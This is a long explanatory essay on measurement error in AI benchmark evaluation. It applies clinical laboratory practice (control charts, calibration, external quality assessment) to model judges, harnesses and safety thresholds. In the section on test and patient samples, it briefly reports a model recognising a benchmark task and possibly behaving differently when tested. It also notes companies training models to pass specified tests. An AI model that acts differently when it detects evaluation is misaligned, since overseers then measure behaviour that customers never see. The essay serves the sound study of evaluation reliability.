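Zhang and Martinez tested the assumption of independence with seven open models, which judged 250 answers ten times each under three different prompts. The graders tended to repeat their mistakes. On the part of the data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation ρ between two verdicts on the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93. The number of independent verdicts that n repeats are worth is

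n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81.

A method that assumes the verdicts are independent treats ten matching verdicts as near-proof that the grader is right. It underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings Zhang and Martinez tried, and its 95% interval for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value from human labels. When they added a term for the correlation between verdicts, the 95% intervals on the balanced data contained the human-label value about 90% of the time.

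The weakest of the seven graders, which has a billion parameters, accepted 79% of wrong answers and 88% of right ones, so its J was only 0.09. It would give a model that is right half the time a score of about 83%, and the correction would multiply any error by eleven. The best grader had a J of about 0.91, so its scores would need hardly any correction.

### When the error rates don't carry over

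The formula also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the answers being scored as on those used to check it. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, gives some reason to doubt this. Its main grader, GPT-5.4-mini, differed from the average of human reviewers by only 0.01 points across all the solutions. On single solutions it was off by 10.8 points on average, so its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out. When judging whether the result was correct, its correlation with human grades was 0.76 on solutions written by people and 0.62 on those written by language models. A narrower range of quality among the models' solutions may partly explain the fall. Still, evaluators who measure a grader's error rates on students' work shouldn't assume that those rates hold for a model's.

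A grader may also favor some models over others. Anand separated this effect from other sources of variation in 350,000 ratings that nine graders gave to 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt. With a single grader, adding questions doesn't reduce the effect, just as repeating a measurement in one laboratory doesn't reduce that laboratory's bias. Even with unlimited questions, two systems would have to differ by 0.40 to 1.09 points on a scale of 0 to 5 before a single grader could reliably tell them apart. The median improvement among the 60 that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points.

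These limits are somewhat pessimistic, because Anand deliberately included a weak grader and an outdated one. The effect almost disappeared when the graders chose the better of two answers instead of rating each one, but a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when it was shown first than when it was shown second. Evaluators can balance this bias by showing each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of requests.

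The safest remedy is to have people grade a random sample of the evaluated model's answers. If the grader accepts 57.5% of all the answers, and in the sample it accepts 7 percentage points more than the people do, the corrected score is 50.5%. This method requires no assumption about how the grader errs on other models, but it needs a new sample for every model and relies on the human grades being right.

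For graders that give marks on a scale, the same remedy is what a laboratory calls calibration. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school-leaving exam, each out of 1,000 points. Every model's marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, so by that measure the models were almost interchangeable. But the strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average for the same essays. Averaging several marks from one model made the result more stable but no closer to the human marks.

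Adjusting each grader against a set of human-marked essays removed the constant part of its error. In the worst case, the share of essays that a grader wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%. Between 30 and 100 marked essays were enough for most of the possible improvement. The adjustment could not remove disagreements about particular essays. The human marks are also a weak reference, because they come from unidentified markers on practice websites. However, the 219-point gap between the models doesn't depend on those marks.

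Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same companies. The severity changed in every pair, once by 133 points. A correction for one version of a grader may therefore be wrong for the next. If a school used the old version to mark a class's essays in spring and the new one in autumn, the class could seem to have become much better or worse at writing.

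## Control samples and outside checks for AI evaluations

A school could catch a change in its essay grader by giving each new version some essays that the old version had already marked. Clinical laboratories similarly measure control samples every day, and they occasionally measure samples sent by an outside body. AI evaluation teams could do both, although a model is harder to use as a control than a vial of serum.

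### The control chart

In 1950 the pathologists Stanley Levey and E.R. Jennings proposed that medical laboratories adopt Walter Shewhart's control chart, a tool for monitoring the stability of a process (*A historical perspective of quality control*, MLO). To set up a chart, a laboratory measures a stable control sample on at least 20 different days and calculates the mean and standard deviation (SD), according to Medical Algorithms. The laboratory then draws lines at the mean and at 1, 2 and 3 SDs on either side, and plots every new control result.

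A laboratory that stopped work whenever a control fell outside the 2 SD lines would have many false alarms, because a normally distributed result falls outside them 4.6% of the time even when nothing is wrong. With n independent controls, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9545^n, which is 8.9% for two controls and 13.0% for three. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* (Gruber, Hausch and Mueller, 2024) gives the same figures. A laboratory with two controls for each of 20 tests would have an 84% chance of at least one false alarm in each round. Lines at 3 SDs cause few false alarms but miss smaller errors.

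In 1981, James Westgard and colleagues published a compromise that combines several rules, each with a low false-alarm rate. The table gives the main rules as Westgard defines them in *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules*. The last column gives the chance that a single control, or a given group of controls, breaks the rule when nothing has changed.

| Rule | The laboratory rejects a run if | Most sensitive to | False alarms |
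|---|---|---|---|
| 1-3s | One control is more than 3 SDs from the mean | Random error | 0.3% |
| 2-2s | Two controls in a row are beyond the same 2 SD line | Systematic error | 0.1% |
| R-4s | One control in a run is more than 2 SDs above the mean and another more than 2 SDs below it | Random error | 0.1% |
| 4-1s | Four controls in a row are beyond the same 1 SD line | Systematic error | 0.1% |
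| 10x | Ten controls in a row are on the same side of the mean | Systematic error | 0.2% |

A systematic error pushes results in the same direction, so the rules that count results in a row detect it best. Extra random error scatters results in both directions, so it shows up as single extreme values or a wide gap between two controls. In the original procedure, one result more than 2 standard deviations from the mean is only a warning to check the other rules. Westgard's *QC*, an article on the chances of rejection, reports that combinations of these rules falsely reject at most 5% of runs with up to four controls.

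### A frozen model as the control

An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can serve as a control. A team that keeps a copy knows the model has not changed. A hosted model is less suitable because its provider may update or withdraw it.

Suppose a team runs such a model on its benchmark alongside every batch of new models. Twenty baseline runs on different days have a mean of 71.0% and an SD of 1.2 points. The 2 SD lines are at 68.6% and 73.4%, and the 3 SD lines are at 67.4% and 74.6%.

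In the next session the control scores 74.0%, which is 2.5 SDs above the mean. This is a warning, but about one session in 22 would produce a warning by chance. In the following session it scores 73.6%, or 2.2 SDs above the mean. Neither score is beyond 3 SDs, but together they break the 2-2s rule. A given pair of sessions would break this rule by chance only about once in a thousand times.

The team should hold back its new scores and look for the cause. The grader may have become more lenient, or someone may have updated the harness (the software that puts the questions to the model and collects its answers). The server may also have changed, for example by cutting off fewer long answers.

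The chart cannot reveal an error that was already present when the baseline was set, such as a mistake in the answer key or a harness that has always misread some answers. A laboratory control has the same limitation when its target comes from the laboratory's own past readings.

A baseline of 20 runs is also rather short, because it leaves a 95% interval for the SD of about 0.9 to 1.75 points. If the true SD is 1.75, about 17% of sessions will cross the 2 SD lines by chance instead of 4.6%. Doing all 20 runs in one afternoon would make this worse, because the SD would not include any variation between days.

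Small changes can go unnoticed for a long time. With only the 1-3s and 2-2s rules, a lasting rise of 2.4 points sets off an alarm after about four sessions on average, but a rise of 1.2 points takes about 26. Averaging four control runs per session halves the SD of the session result, so the smaller rise also takes about four sessions, provided the variation is between runs and not between sessions.

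Comparing results question by question would be even more sensitive. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler and colleagues used this kind of comparison to check whether technical changes had made models worse, and could distinguish drops as small as 0.3% from noise. The same test should work when the model stays fixed and the set-up changes.

Laboratories usually measure two controls, one with a low value and one with a higher value. Evaluation teams have good reason to do the same, because the effect of changing the grader depends on the model's score. If a team replaced an error-free grader with the one discussed earlier, which accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones, this control's expected score would rise from 71% to 73.3%, about as much as in the example. The expected score of a control at 80% would stay the same, so a team using only that control would miss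 the change.

### After an alarm

Gruber and colleagues warn laboratories against simply measuring the same vial again, because the second result will often be within the limits. Even after a lasting shift of 2 SDs, half of all runs still fall inside the 2 SD lines. An evaluation team that reran its control until the score looked normal would make the same mistake.

The laboratory should instead open a fresh vial of the control material. If the new control fails too, the laboratory stops releasing results, then finds and corrects the fault. It then retests patients' samples in batches of ten, working back from the alarm towards the time the fault began. An evaluation team could do the equivalent by retesting the models it has evaluated since the last normal control session.

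Regrading the stored baseline answers can help a team locate the fault. If the verdicts differ from the original ones, the grader has changed. If they match, the fault is more likely in the harness or the server. The check should also cover the grader's instructions, since *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* found that small changes to a model judge's prompt can alter an evaluation's conclusions.

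In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) developed a continuous version of this check for companies that use a model judge to monitor a product. When the product's score falls, either the product has got worse or the judge has changed. Li therefore had the current judge regularly re-mark a fixed set of answers that people had already marked. Changes to the product cannot affect these answers, so if the gap between the judge's marks and the human marks shifts, the judge must have changed.

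Li attributes a product alarm to the judge if the alarm on the fixed answers comes before it or soon after. In one experiment, a newer version of Google's Gemini replaced the judge without notice, and the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which set off false product alarms, the method was correct in 110 of 120 runs. In a second experiment, on summaries, the stricter prompt had a larger effect, and the method was correct in all 240 runs.

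Frequent checking requires a suitable statistical test. Li also tried a common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test every time a new result arrives. It gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, because each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm, as each extra control does in a laboratory. Li's own test limits the overall chance of a false alarm no matter how often the team checks.

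If the product and the judge change at about the same time, the method attributes the change in scores to the judge and leaves the product's condition unknown. The fixed answers come from the old product, so they may not reveal that the judge has become worse if the decline affects only its marking of a new style of answer.

### What evaluation teams already do

Evaluation teams do not seem to publish control charts for a frozen model run with every batch. Some come close by monitoring a live product with a fixed set of questions. One public tracker, for example, tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every day. In a January 2026 discussion of the tracker on Hacker News, a technology forum, a member of the Claude Code team said that a change had introduced a fault into the harness on 26 January and that the team had reversed the change on 28 January.

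One of the creators of SWE-bench pointed out in the same discussion that the tracker apparently ran only 50 tasks once a day. Judging by Bjarnason and colleagues' typical SD of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, the SD on 50 would be about 4.7 points, so ordinary daily variation could hide a considerable fault. The SWE-bench creator suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would reduce the SD to between 0.6 and 0.9 points. Averaging over the day would also smooth out the effect of busy servers. Another participant objected that customers experience slow or overloaded servers, so a tracker should measure their effect. This objection holds only if the tracker is meant to monitor the service rather than the model.

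### Whether an old model reacts like a new one

A control sample is useful only if faults affect it the same way they affect patients' samples. A frozen model is commutable, in the laboratory's sense, for a change of harness if its scores under the old and new harnesses are related in the same way as those of the models under test.

A control model will probably miss some faults that affect other models. Suppose a server starts cutting off answers after 8,000 tokens. An old control model that answers in 500 tokens will score the same as before, so the control chart will look normal, while a new reasoning model that needs 20,000 tokens will lose many points. A tighter memory limit could likewise affect only the models that install large software packages.

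METR (2026) collected some direct evidence when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It compared the two using five models on the same tasks, and measured each model's time horizon, METR's term for the length of task that a model completes half the time.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
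| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

If METR had used only GPT-4o as a control, it might have concluded that Inspect shortened time horizons by a third. Correcting Claude Opus 4.5's Inspect result by the same factor would have raised it from 270 to 414 minutes, but its Vivaria result was only 289 minutes.

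When METR compared the scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria than with Inspect, and the other three models showed no significant difference. This is only weak evidence that the choice of tool affected the models differently, because an effect can be significant in one model and not in another even if its true size is the same in both. METR also repeated the comparison on its revised tasks with three of the models and found very little difference. In that comparison, o3 did slightly better with Inspect, at 119 minutes against 116 with Vivaria.

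The five models show no clear effect of age either. The two with significant differences are OpenAI's and the other three are Anthropic's, so how each company trains its models to use tools may matter more than when it released them.

Clinical laboratories have clearer evidence that the choice of control matters. Ricós and colleagues describe a Dutch scheme that sent laboratories two kinds of sample for measuring six enzymes. Results varied between laboratories by 2.2% to 4.9% on the commutable samples and by 4.6% to 10.8% on the ordinary samples. Much of the apparent disagreement on the ordinary samples therefore came from the samples themselves and would not have affected patients.

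Checking commutability takes a lot of work. *Experiences and challenges for EQA providers in assessing the commutability* concludes that organisers cannot test every batch of their material. A comparable check for a benchmark would require running several current models on the old and new set-ups after every important change. When METR updated its tests, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

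A cheaper precaution is to keep several controls, including a recent open-weight model that reasons at length and uses tools. When a control becomes outdated, the team can run its replacement alongside it for 20 sessions to establish a new baseline before retiring the old control.

### Samples from outside

A laboratory's own controls cannot reveal an error that was there from the start, so the laboratory also needs samples whose values were determined elsewhere. Belk and Sunderman showed this in 1947 by having about 60 American laboratories measure nine substances in prepared solutions. According to Ricós and colleagues, only about 35% of the results were satisfactory, about half were unsatisfactory, and another 15% were gross errors.

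The survey began in Pennsylvania in 1946, and by 1949 a national version had 650 participants, according to the College of American Pathologists (CAP). Britain started its own scheme in 1969 with a grant of £500. According to The Biomedical Scientist, the organisers planned to resolve all the issues in two years and then stop, but the work was still going on 50 years later.

Organisers of such schemes, known as external quality assessment, usually give each result a z-score:

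z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / SD chosen for the assessment

A common convention accepts z-scores between −2 and 2, treats those from 2 to 3 in either direction as a warning, and requires action beyond 3. If a glucose sample has an assigned value of 100 mg/dL and a laboratory reports 106, an SD of 4 gives a z-score of 1.5, and the result passes. The same result gets a warning if the SD is 2, because the z-score is then 3. The choice of SD can therefore decide whether a result passes. Ricós and colleagues report that the maximum deviation accepted for cholesterol once varied from 3% to 18% among European schemes.

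The assigned value matters just as much, since an average of the participants' results includes any error they share. Ricós and colleagues describe a ranking that sorts schemes into six categories by whether their samples are commutable, whether a reference method fixes the values, and whether laboratories measure each sample more than once. Only schemes in the top two categories can check accuracy, and only those in the first can also check whether a laboratory reproduces its own results.

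A scheme in the top category can reveal faults that the others do not. A Spanish scheme of this kind tested 18 common substances over four years, and results from different groups of instruments agreed well enough for only two, potassium and the enzyme creatine kinase. In Spain's ordinary scheme, 90% of participants met the limits for total error in 2018. The two results are not directly comparable, but passing an ordinary scheme does not guarantee that instruments agree on patients' blood.

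### Test samples and patients' samples

An outside check would be of little use if laboratories took special care with its samples. US law therefore requires a laboratory to test the samples "in the same manner as it tests patient specimens" (42 CFR § 493.801, reproduced in MedTraining's *Proficiency Testing Attestation*). The laboratory must test them along with its regular workload, using its routine methods and the staff who normally do the work.

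According to FindLaw's *Condition*, the analyst and the laboratory's director must sign a statement that the outside sample was tested in the same way as patients' samples, and the laboratory must keep the statement for at least two years. The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, explains that the rule also covers the number of measurements, so a laboratory that measures a patient's sample once must measure the outside sample once.

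The number of readings matters because averaging reduces random error in the result. A laboratory that secretly averaged five readings of each outside sample, but read each patient's sample only once, would look more than twice as precise as it was for its patients.

AI companies and evaluators have no such rule. They may write a special prompt for a benchmark, or let a model try each question several times and submit the majority answer. Taking the majority of five answers can raise a score from 80% to 94%, as in the earlier example, but a customer who asks only once does not benefit.

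Such methods are legitimate if the aim is to find the best a model can do, as it often is in safety testing, provided readers know about them. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports specify what claim the set-up was designed to test, because the harness can change how well a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. A signed statement like the laboratory's could also disclose whether customers get the same prompt, number of tries and computing budget.

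Laboratory staff might treat an outside sample differently from a patient's, but the analyser cannot detect where the sample came from. A language model may infer that a question belongs to a benchmark, as GPT-5.2 did when its reasoning on a SWE-bench task mentioned hidden tests. If the model then behaves differently, evaluators who followed their routine exactly may still have measured behaviour that no customer will see. Mixing test questions with real requests of the same kind should help, although a model could still detect features that only the test questions share.

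### NIST's hidden tests

In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that it keeps secret to prevent questions from leaking into training. NIST (2026) set out the plan in a road map dated 24 July. Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit models for NIST to run. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period.

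The programme has four phases. In the first, NIST accepts only a few more tests and models while it works out its procedures. Later phases add more kinds of task and then many more tests, and NIST eventually aims to have hundreds. NIST has not set dates for the later phases, which depend on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the three tests AITE began with. Lower values are better on all three. NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists only one model so far, "Example Model 1", with a submission date of 1 May 2026.

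| Test | Task | Trials | Measure | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Give the probabilities that a measurement image shows two quantum dots, one or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Human genome variants | Decide whether software identified all the listed genetic variants correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
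| Public safety events | Decide whether three video frames show evidence of an emergency | 3,000 | Weighted cost of errors | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

The genome result is worse than guessing. The measure gives equal weight to two errors, wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a set of variants, so a coin toss would average 0.5, and the result's entire interval is above that. Publishing intervals with every result is good practice, but results from one unnamed model do not yet allow any comparison. NIST also cautions in its *FAQs* against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

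Secrecy also makes errors in a test harder to find. Outside engineers could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them. If experts mislabelled some of AITE's images, only NIST and the data provider could notice.

AITE closely resembles external quality assessment if the model counts as the instrument, because every model receives the same hidden samples and the experts' labels serve as assigned values. The resemblance is weaker if the instrument is the whole evaluation, including its harness, server and grader, because NIST is then the only laboratory. An external quality assessment scheme would send the same samples to many evaluation teams and compare the scores they reported.

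### What a scheme for evaluators would need

An organiser could send teams two kinds of sample. One would be a set of stored answers, such as 500 answers of which independent experts had judged 350 correct. Any team whose grader gave a score other than 70% would know that its grading was wrong, and by how much. The other would be a frozen open-weight model, which would test the harness and the server as well as the grader.

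The model's assigned value would have to come from reference runs that follow a written protocol. If the standard deviation is 1.2 points per run, the average of 100 runs would have a standard error of 0.12 points. The model should resemble those that teams now evaluate, or the results may not apply to them.

The expected score should be unpublished, because a team that knows it will look for mistakes if its own score is lower and stop looking once the two match. The organiser could avoid this by slightly retraining a known model and requiring teams to submit their scores before they compare results.

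Ideally, each team would test the model under the written protocol and again with its usual set-up. The first score would reveal any mistakes the team made in following the protocol. The second would show how much the scores teams normally publish depend on which team ran the test. Repeating each test a few times would separate a team's own random error from the differences between teams.

Z-scores could fail to reveal a faulty result if only a few teams took part. If the organiser uses the participants' own mean and SD, no result can be more than (n − 1)/√n SDs from the mean, where n is the number of teams. For three teams the limit is 1.15, so even Singapore's faulty GSM8K score of 89.9% had a z-score of only −1.1. A z-score can exceed 2 only with at least six teams, and 3 only with at least eleven. If the organiser had fixed an assigned value of 96% and an SD of 1 point beforehand, the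 same score would have had a z-score of −6.1.

A scheme that used only the frozen model would miss errors in the benchmark's answer key if the reference run used the same key. The stored answers could reveal those errors if the experts judged the answers without consulting the key.

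## What to report for a ranking, a trend or a fixed threshold

A laboratory that learns from an outside scheme that its results are biased should correct them if it can. The harm the bias does in the meantime depends on what doctors use the results for.

Suppose an analyser reads HbA1c, the marker of long-term blood sugar, 0.3 percentage points too high, with an SD of 0.15. A diabetes patient's true value falls from 8.0% to 7.2% during treatment. The analyser gives about 8.3% and later about 7.5%, so the doctor still sees an improvement of about 0.8 points. The bias cancels because it affects both results equally, but the random errors don't cancel. The difference between two results has an SD of 0.15 × √2, or about 0.21 points, so noise alone will produce an apparent change of more than 0.4 points about 6% of the time.

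Diagnosis is different because doctors compare the result with a fixed limit, usually 6.5%. On this analyser, someone with a true HbA1c of 6.3% has a 75% chance of a result at or above the limit, compared with 9% on an unbiased analyser with the same SD. Doctors often ask for a second test before they diagnose diabetes. If both results have to reach the limit, the chance of a wrong diagnosis falls from 9% to 0.8% on the unbiased analyser, but only from 75% to 56% on the biased one.

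People use benchmark scores to rank models, track a model across versions, and decide whether a model has reached a fixed threshold.

| Use of the score | Errors that largely cancel | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models on the same questions | The difficulty of the questions, and faults in the key or grader that cost every model about the same | Random error in each score, and any bias that differs between models |
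| Following successive versions | Any bias that stays constant | Random error, and the effect of any change in the questions, grader or set-up |
| Comparing one model with a fixed threshold | None | All of them |

### Why rankings hold up better than scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. He makes this argument in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay with the same title as his 2025 book. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken, though not beyond repair.

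Hardt's evidence comes mostly from image recognition. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on ImageNet, the much larger benchmark that dominated the field in the 2010s. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that was as different from ImageNet as they could make it, except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The scores themselves did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

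In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo cites a more direct test. Researchers collected new test images for ImageNet, and models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on them, but the models' order hardly changed.

A ranking can be correct even if the bias differs between models. If three models score 80%, 75% and 70% on an old test and 69%, 62% and 56% on a new one, their scores have fallen by 11, 13 and 14 points. The order is unchanged, although the best model's lead over the next has grown from 5 points to 7. The order stays correct as long as the differences in bias are smaller than the gaps between the models, but measuring the size of a lead requires the biases to be equal.

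### Biases that differ between models

The stability of image rankings is weak evidence about language models, as Hardt himself points out. In the ImageNet era, researchers trained competing models on the same data. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, and evaluators can't check what was in each model's training data. A worse model may rank higher because its training data included better preparation for the test. In the earlier example, memorising a tenth of the answers raised a model's score from 70% to 73%, which would put it ahead of a better model that scores 72%.

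Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. This evens out the preparation but changes the measurand. The score describes what a model can do after that training, which may not interest a customer who wants to use the model as sold. Evaluators also need permission and the technical means to train each model, which many companies do not offer.

Graders can cause the same problem, because model judges tend to favour their own answers. Evaluators can correct for this with hand-graded samples, but Hardt reports that when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction method is no better than collecting twice as many human labels. In that case, a team with 200 hand-graded answers gets at most the precision of 400 hand-graded answers without a judge.

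Rankings based on a model's average rank across tasks can also change when other models are added, even if the leading models' answers stay the same. Suppose that model A beats model B on two tasks out of three. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Someone then adds two weaker models, which finish behind both A and B on those two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's average rank worsens to 2.0 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads. In a laboratory, this would be like a patient's glucose result depending on who else was tested that day. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this problem, but it gives more weight to tasks with widely spread scores than to tasks on which the models score close together.

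Random error still matters when the biases do cancel. On 6 October 2026, the ranking on Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* gave Gemini 4 Argon 68.90% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.04%. MiMo V2.6 Pro had 55.20% and Grok 4.7 had 54.95%. By Wang's rule of thumb for two models that each take the same test once, a lead becomes significant with about 4 × P(1 − P) / lead² questions, where P is the models' score and both P and the lead are fractions. A lead of 1.86 points at scores near 68% would need about 2,500 questions, and a lead of 0.25 points at scores near 55% would need about 160,000. These are rough guides, because the rule is for simple right-or-wrong scores and the ranking uses a combined index, but the second decimal place is still unlikely to mean much.

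### Progress from one version to the next

A company that tests each new version of its model on the same questions, with the same grader and set-up, mainly needs precision, like the doctor following one patient. On the 200-question benchmark, the difference between two versions has an SD of 2.3 points after one run of each, so an improvement of 2.5 points could easily be chance. With nine runs of each, the SD falls to 0.75 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

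The bias may change as the model improves. The grader described earlier, which shrinks every difference to three quarters of its true size, would get the direction of a trend right but understate its slope. Leaks can instead exaggerate improvement, because the longer a benchmark has been public, the more likely its questions are to have reached the training data. Scores can then rise even if the models get no better at answering unfamiliar questions.

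A developer can turn random error into bias by how it chooses which version to announce. Suppose it tests five equally good versions once each and publishes the best score. The best of five normally distributed results is on average 1.16 SDs above the mean, so with an SD of 1.6 points the published score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Running the chosen version again and publishing the new score would remove this bias.

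Choosing the best of several prompts has the same effect. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark and report results from another. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. This split makes results from a small benchmark less precise. If 50 of 200 questions remain for the final test, the standard error for new questions after one run rises from 3.2 points to 6.5. The network acknowledges that the number of questions matters more than the percentage.

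### A fixed threshold

When evaluators compare one model's score with a fixed threshold, there is no second model's score to cancel the bias. Suppose a safety policy requires extra safeguards for any model that would correctly answer at least 75% of a certain kind of computer security question. A model scores 71% on one run of 200 such questions, and hand-grading shows that the grader marks this model 2 points too low. The corrected score is 73%, which is still below the threshold.

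The standard error for new questions is 3.2 points. Ignoring the correction's uncertainty, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is 73 + 1.65 × 3.2, or 78.3%, so we can't rule out that the model is over the threshold. Unlimited runs of the same 200 questions would lower the limit only to 77.6%. A single run of 2,000 similar questions would lower it to 74.7%, which would be enough to rule that out.

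A safety policy should use the upper limit because the two possible mistakes have different consequences. Koyejo distinguishes a benchmark used as a compass to guide development from one used as a certificate that a system is ready. A developer misled by a compass usually wastes some of its own training time, whereas a wrong certificate harms people who had no part in the measurement. A company that distrusts a score can often try the system on a small scale first, but Koyejo notes that a regulator has less freedom to do this and also faces companies that train their models to pass whatever test the rules specify.

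A poor prompt can also keep a dangerous model's score below the threshold. The international network warns that evaluators may underestimate a model's abilities if they make too little effort to bring them out. This may not matter much for a ranking if the effort is equally poor for every model. With a fixed threshold, however, the full underestimate affects the result, and repeated runs with the same prompt will not reveal it.

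Many thresholds also concern something a benchmark doesn't measure directly, such as whether a model would help a beginner carry out an attack. Researchers can test this with an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the usual resources, such as an internet search. The network's guidance doesn't cover uplift studies, but in November 2026 NIST asked for comments on a separate draft that does, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). An uplift study gives evaluators an outcome to check their benchmark against, as observed tax returns would in the earlier example.

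### Adding errors or correcting them

How wrong a single result might be depends on both bias and random error, and laboratories have long disagreed about how to combine them.

The total error approach adds bias and imprecision, usually as |bias| + 1.65 × SD. For a benchmark score with a bias of 3 points and an SD of 1.6, this gives 3 + 2.6, or 5.6 points. With a bias this large, practically all the large errors are in one direction, so 95% of single results will be within 5.6 points of the reference value. If there is no bias, errors are equally likely in both directions and 1.65 SDs cover only 90% of results, which is a good reason to use 1.96 or 2 instead, as MedCalc and Coskun do.

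Under the measurement uncertainty approach, the laboratory corrects a known bias, here by removing the 3 points. It then combines the random error with the uncertainty of the correction by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the bias estimate has a standard error of 1 point, the combined uncertainty is √(1.6² + 1²), or about 1.9 points. Doubling it gives an interval of about ±3.8 points around the corrected score.

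Quadrature suits independent errors because they sometimes offset each other. A known bias always shifts results in the same direction, so it should not be treated as another random error. German guidelines for medical laboratories nevertheless combine the bias and the SD in quadrature. In the example, their method would give √(3² + 1.6²), or 3.4 points, which is a typical error, not a limit.

Supporters of total error can reply that doctors receive results with the bias still in them, and that many laboratories have no reference good enough to correct it. This is a reasonable defence of the formula for routine laboratory work, but it is less convincing for published benchmark scores. Evaluators can usually estimate a grader's bias by having people grade a sample of the answers. Readers comparing two models also don't need an allowance for a bias that both scores share, and adding one would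 make the models look harder to tell apart than they are.

Total error is still useful for deciding whether a set-up is good enough. For example, the organiser of an outside scheme could require teams to stay within 4 points of the assigned value and let each team choose whether to reduce its bias or its noise.

The main disadvantage of a single figure is that it hides the cause of the error. Three set-ups can have the same total error but need different repairs.

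| Set-up | Bias | SD of one run | Total error, one run | Total error, average of nine runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly noisy | 0 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| Mixed | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Biased | 5.6 | 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Averaging nine runs removes two thirds of the error from the noisy set-up but none from the biased one, which needs a correction or a better grader. A team that knew only the 5.6 figure could not tell whether it needed more runs or one of those fixes.

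Neither approach deals with a bias that nobody has estimated. If evaluators don't know how many questions have leaked and enter zero for the leak's effect, the result will look better than it is. The only honest solution is to list the bias as not estimated.

### An entry for a model report

The following entry is for an imagined model on the 200-question benchmark. It keeps random error, bias and the unknown parts separate.

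| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity claimed | Share of questions of this kind that the model answers correctly on a single try |
| Score | 70.0%, average of five runs |
| Run-to-run SD | 1.6 points |
| 95% interval, same questions | 68.6% to 71.4% |
| 95% interval, new questions | 64.3% to 75.7% |
| Settings | Model version, provider, prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, length limit, tools, and versions of the benchmark and harness |
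| Answer key | 2 faulty entries in a random sample of 100 (95% interval for all 200 questions: 1% to 5.5%) |
| Grader | In 200 randomly chosen answers, wrongly rejected 8 and wrongly accepted 2, a bias of −3.0 points (standard error 1.6) |
| Score corrected for the grader | 73.0%, with a 95% interval for new questions of 66.5% to 79.5% |
| Not estimated | Variation between days and between teams, leaked questions, whether the model recognised the test, and whether the score predicts success at real work |

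The corrected score has a wider interval than the original because the grader's bias is uncertain. Its standard error is 3.3 points, which combines 2.9 points for new questions and 1.6 points for the correction in quadrature. The corrected score is still probably closer to the truth, so reporting only the original score and its narrower interval would give a more precise but probably less accurate result.

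A company planning to update the model would look at the run-to-run SD in this entry and keep the settings unchanged for the next version. Someone applying a safety threshold would start from the corrected score and its upper limit, then read the last line carefully. The intervals are not much help for a ranking, because two models' intervals can overlap widely even when one model is clearly better on the same questions. The entry should therefore come with the results for each question and run, so that others can make the paired comparison.

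Few teams can afford all of this for every benchmark. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security advises evaluators with limited resources to settle first what decision the work will inform and which results would change it. On that principle, a team comparing two close models should spend its money on more questions and runs, while a team testing a model against a threshold should first check the answer key, the grader and the prompt.

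Tests of dangerous abilities are an exception to publishing everything. According to the same post, Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold details such as questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks. Evaluators could still publish the SD, the intervals and the error rates, since none of these reveals a question.

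### What the guidance asks for

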